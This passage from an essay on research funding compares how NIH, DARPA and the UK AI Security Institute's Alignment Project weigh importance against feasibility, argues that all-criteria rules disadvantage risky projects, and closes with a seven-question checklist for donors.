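Under NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework*, which applies to most research applications due since 25 January 2025, reviewers give one score for the importance of the research and another for its rigour and feasibility, each from 1 (best) to 9. They judge only whether the team's expertise and resources are sufficient, without scoring them, because NIH wants to limit the influence of a scientist's general reputation.

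Reviewers also give an overall score, and NIH tells them not to average. The importance score sets the best overall score a project can get, since good methods can't make an unimportant result important. A flawless study of a trivial question might score 7 for importance and 1 for feasibility. The average would be 4, but under the NIH rule the study can do no better than 7. This is similar to multiplying, but less symmetrical, because reviewers have to decide for themselves how far doubts about feasibility should worsen an important project's score. NIH tells them to weigh those doubts against the potential for major advances, and two reasonable panels could do that very differently.

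DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, uses eight questions written by its former director George Heilmeier. DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* has separate questions about who would care if the project succeeded and why the applicants think their approach will work. The others cover the aim in plain language, current practice and its limits, the risks, the cost, the time, and the mid-term and final "exams" that would show success. The page gives no scores or weights, so the questions help people think about projects without ranking them.

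The exams are especially useful for foundational problems, because a group has to say in advance what would count as a solution. For the self-rewriting program, the mid-term exam might be to produce a definition of "keeping a goal" that outside experts fail to break in six months of trying. A group that can't suggest any exam may still be doing good early work, but nobody should give it a high chance of fully solving the problem.

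The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, leads the Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems under control. According to the institute's *How to apply*, a proposal has to be relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and its team has to be likely to deliver. The institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) states that applicants had to meet all five criteria and that the fund had no preference between immediate and long-term effects, or between theory and experiment.

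| Funder | Importance | Feasibility | How they combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | Scored 1 to 9 | Scored 1 to 9, with risk weighed against possible advances | Importance caps the overall score |
| DARPA | "Who cares?" and what difference success would make | Why it should work, and what the risks are | No stated rule |
| UK AI Security Institute | Relevance to the fund's aims, and practical use | A realistic plan for the time and budget | A proposal must pass every criterion |

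A rule that applicants must pass every test disadvantages projects with one great strength and one weakness. An applicant with a 70 percent chance of passing each of five independent tests has only a 17 percent chance of passing them all. Under this rule, great importance can't make up for a doubtful plan, as it sometimes can at NIH. The fund also asked for clear, tangible outputs, made most payments monthly after researchers reported on milestones, and could ask for part of the money back if a group failed to finish without a valid reason. These are sensible protections for public money, but they favour Bob over Alice unless a good explanation of why an approach fails counts as an output under the agreement.

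The funding decisions were less cautious than the rules might suggest. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications, and that reviewers shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The funded researchers include economists who study how rules and incentives could shape an AI system's behaviour, and physicists who want to make the results of training more predictable. Ambitious theory can evidently win funding if applicants can describe a feasible piece of it. The fund has since closed to applications, and the institute's *The Alignment Project* says a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, so researchers it turned down may not be able to reapply soon.

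Other funders seem to lean towards safe projects too. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) cites evidence by Veugelers and colleagues that the European Research Council's selection process penalised high-risk research. *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026), an essay based on a practitioner's observations, describes how applicants adapt by stressing feasibility and presenting preliminary results, until exploratory work becomes incremental. If both are right, funders who look only at the applications they receive will underestimate this bias, because many researchers will have dropped their riskiest ideas before applying.

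None of the three sets of criteria directly covers whether somebody else would soon produce the same result. Questions about novelty and gaps in knowledge come close, but other teams can soon arrive at an idea that is new today. In the comparison of projects A and B, this factor favoured A more than any other except importance.

### A checklist for funders

Before funding a project, a donor can ask:

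1. What exactly would the group produce if it succeeded, and who would act differently because of it?
2. How much would that particular result matter, leaving aside the importance of its field?
3. What is the chance that this group gets the result, and would the estimate change if the stakes were lower?
4. Would developers use the result in time?
5. Who else might produce it, and how much later?
6. Does the project still look best if the least certain number is wrong by a factor of three?
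7. What will the group publish if it fails?

After the project ends, the donor can compare the result with the answers written down at the start, and ask separately whether those answers were reasonable at the time.
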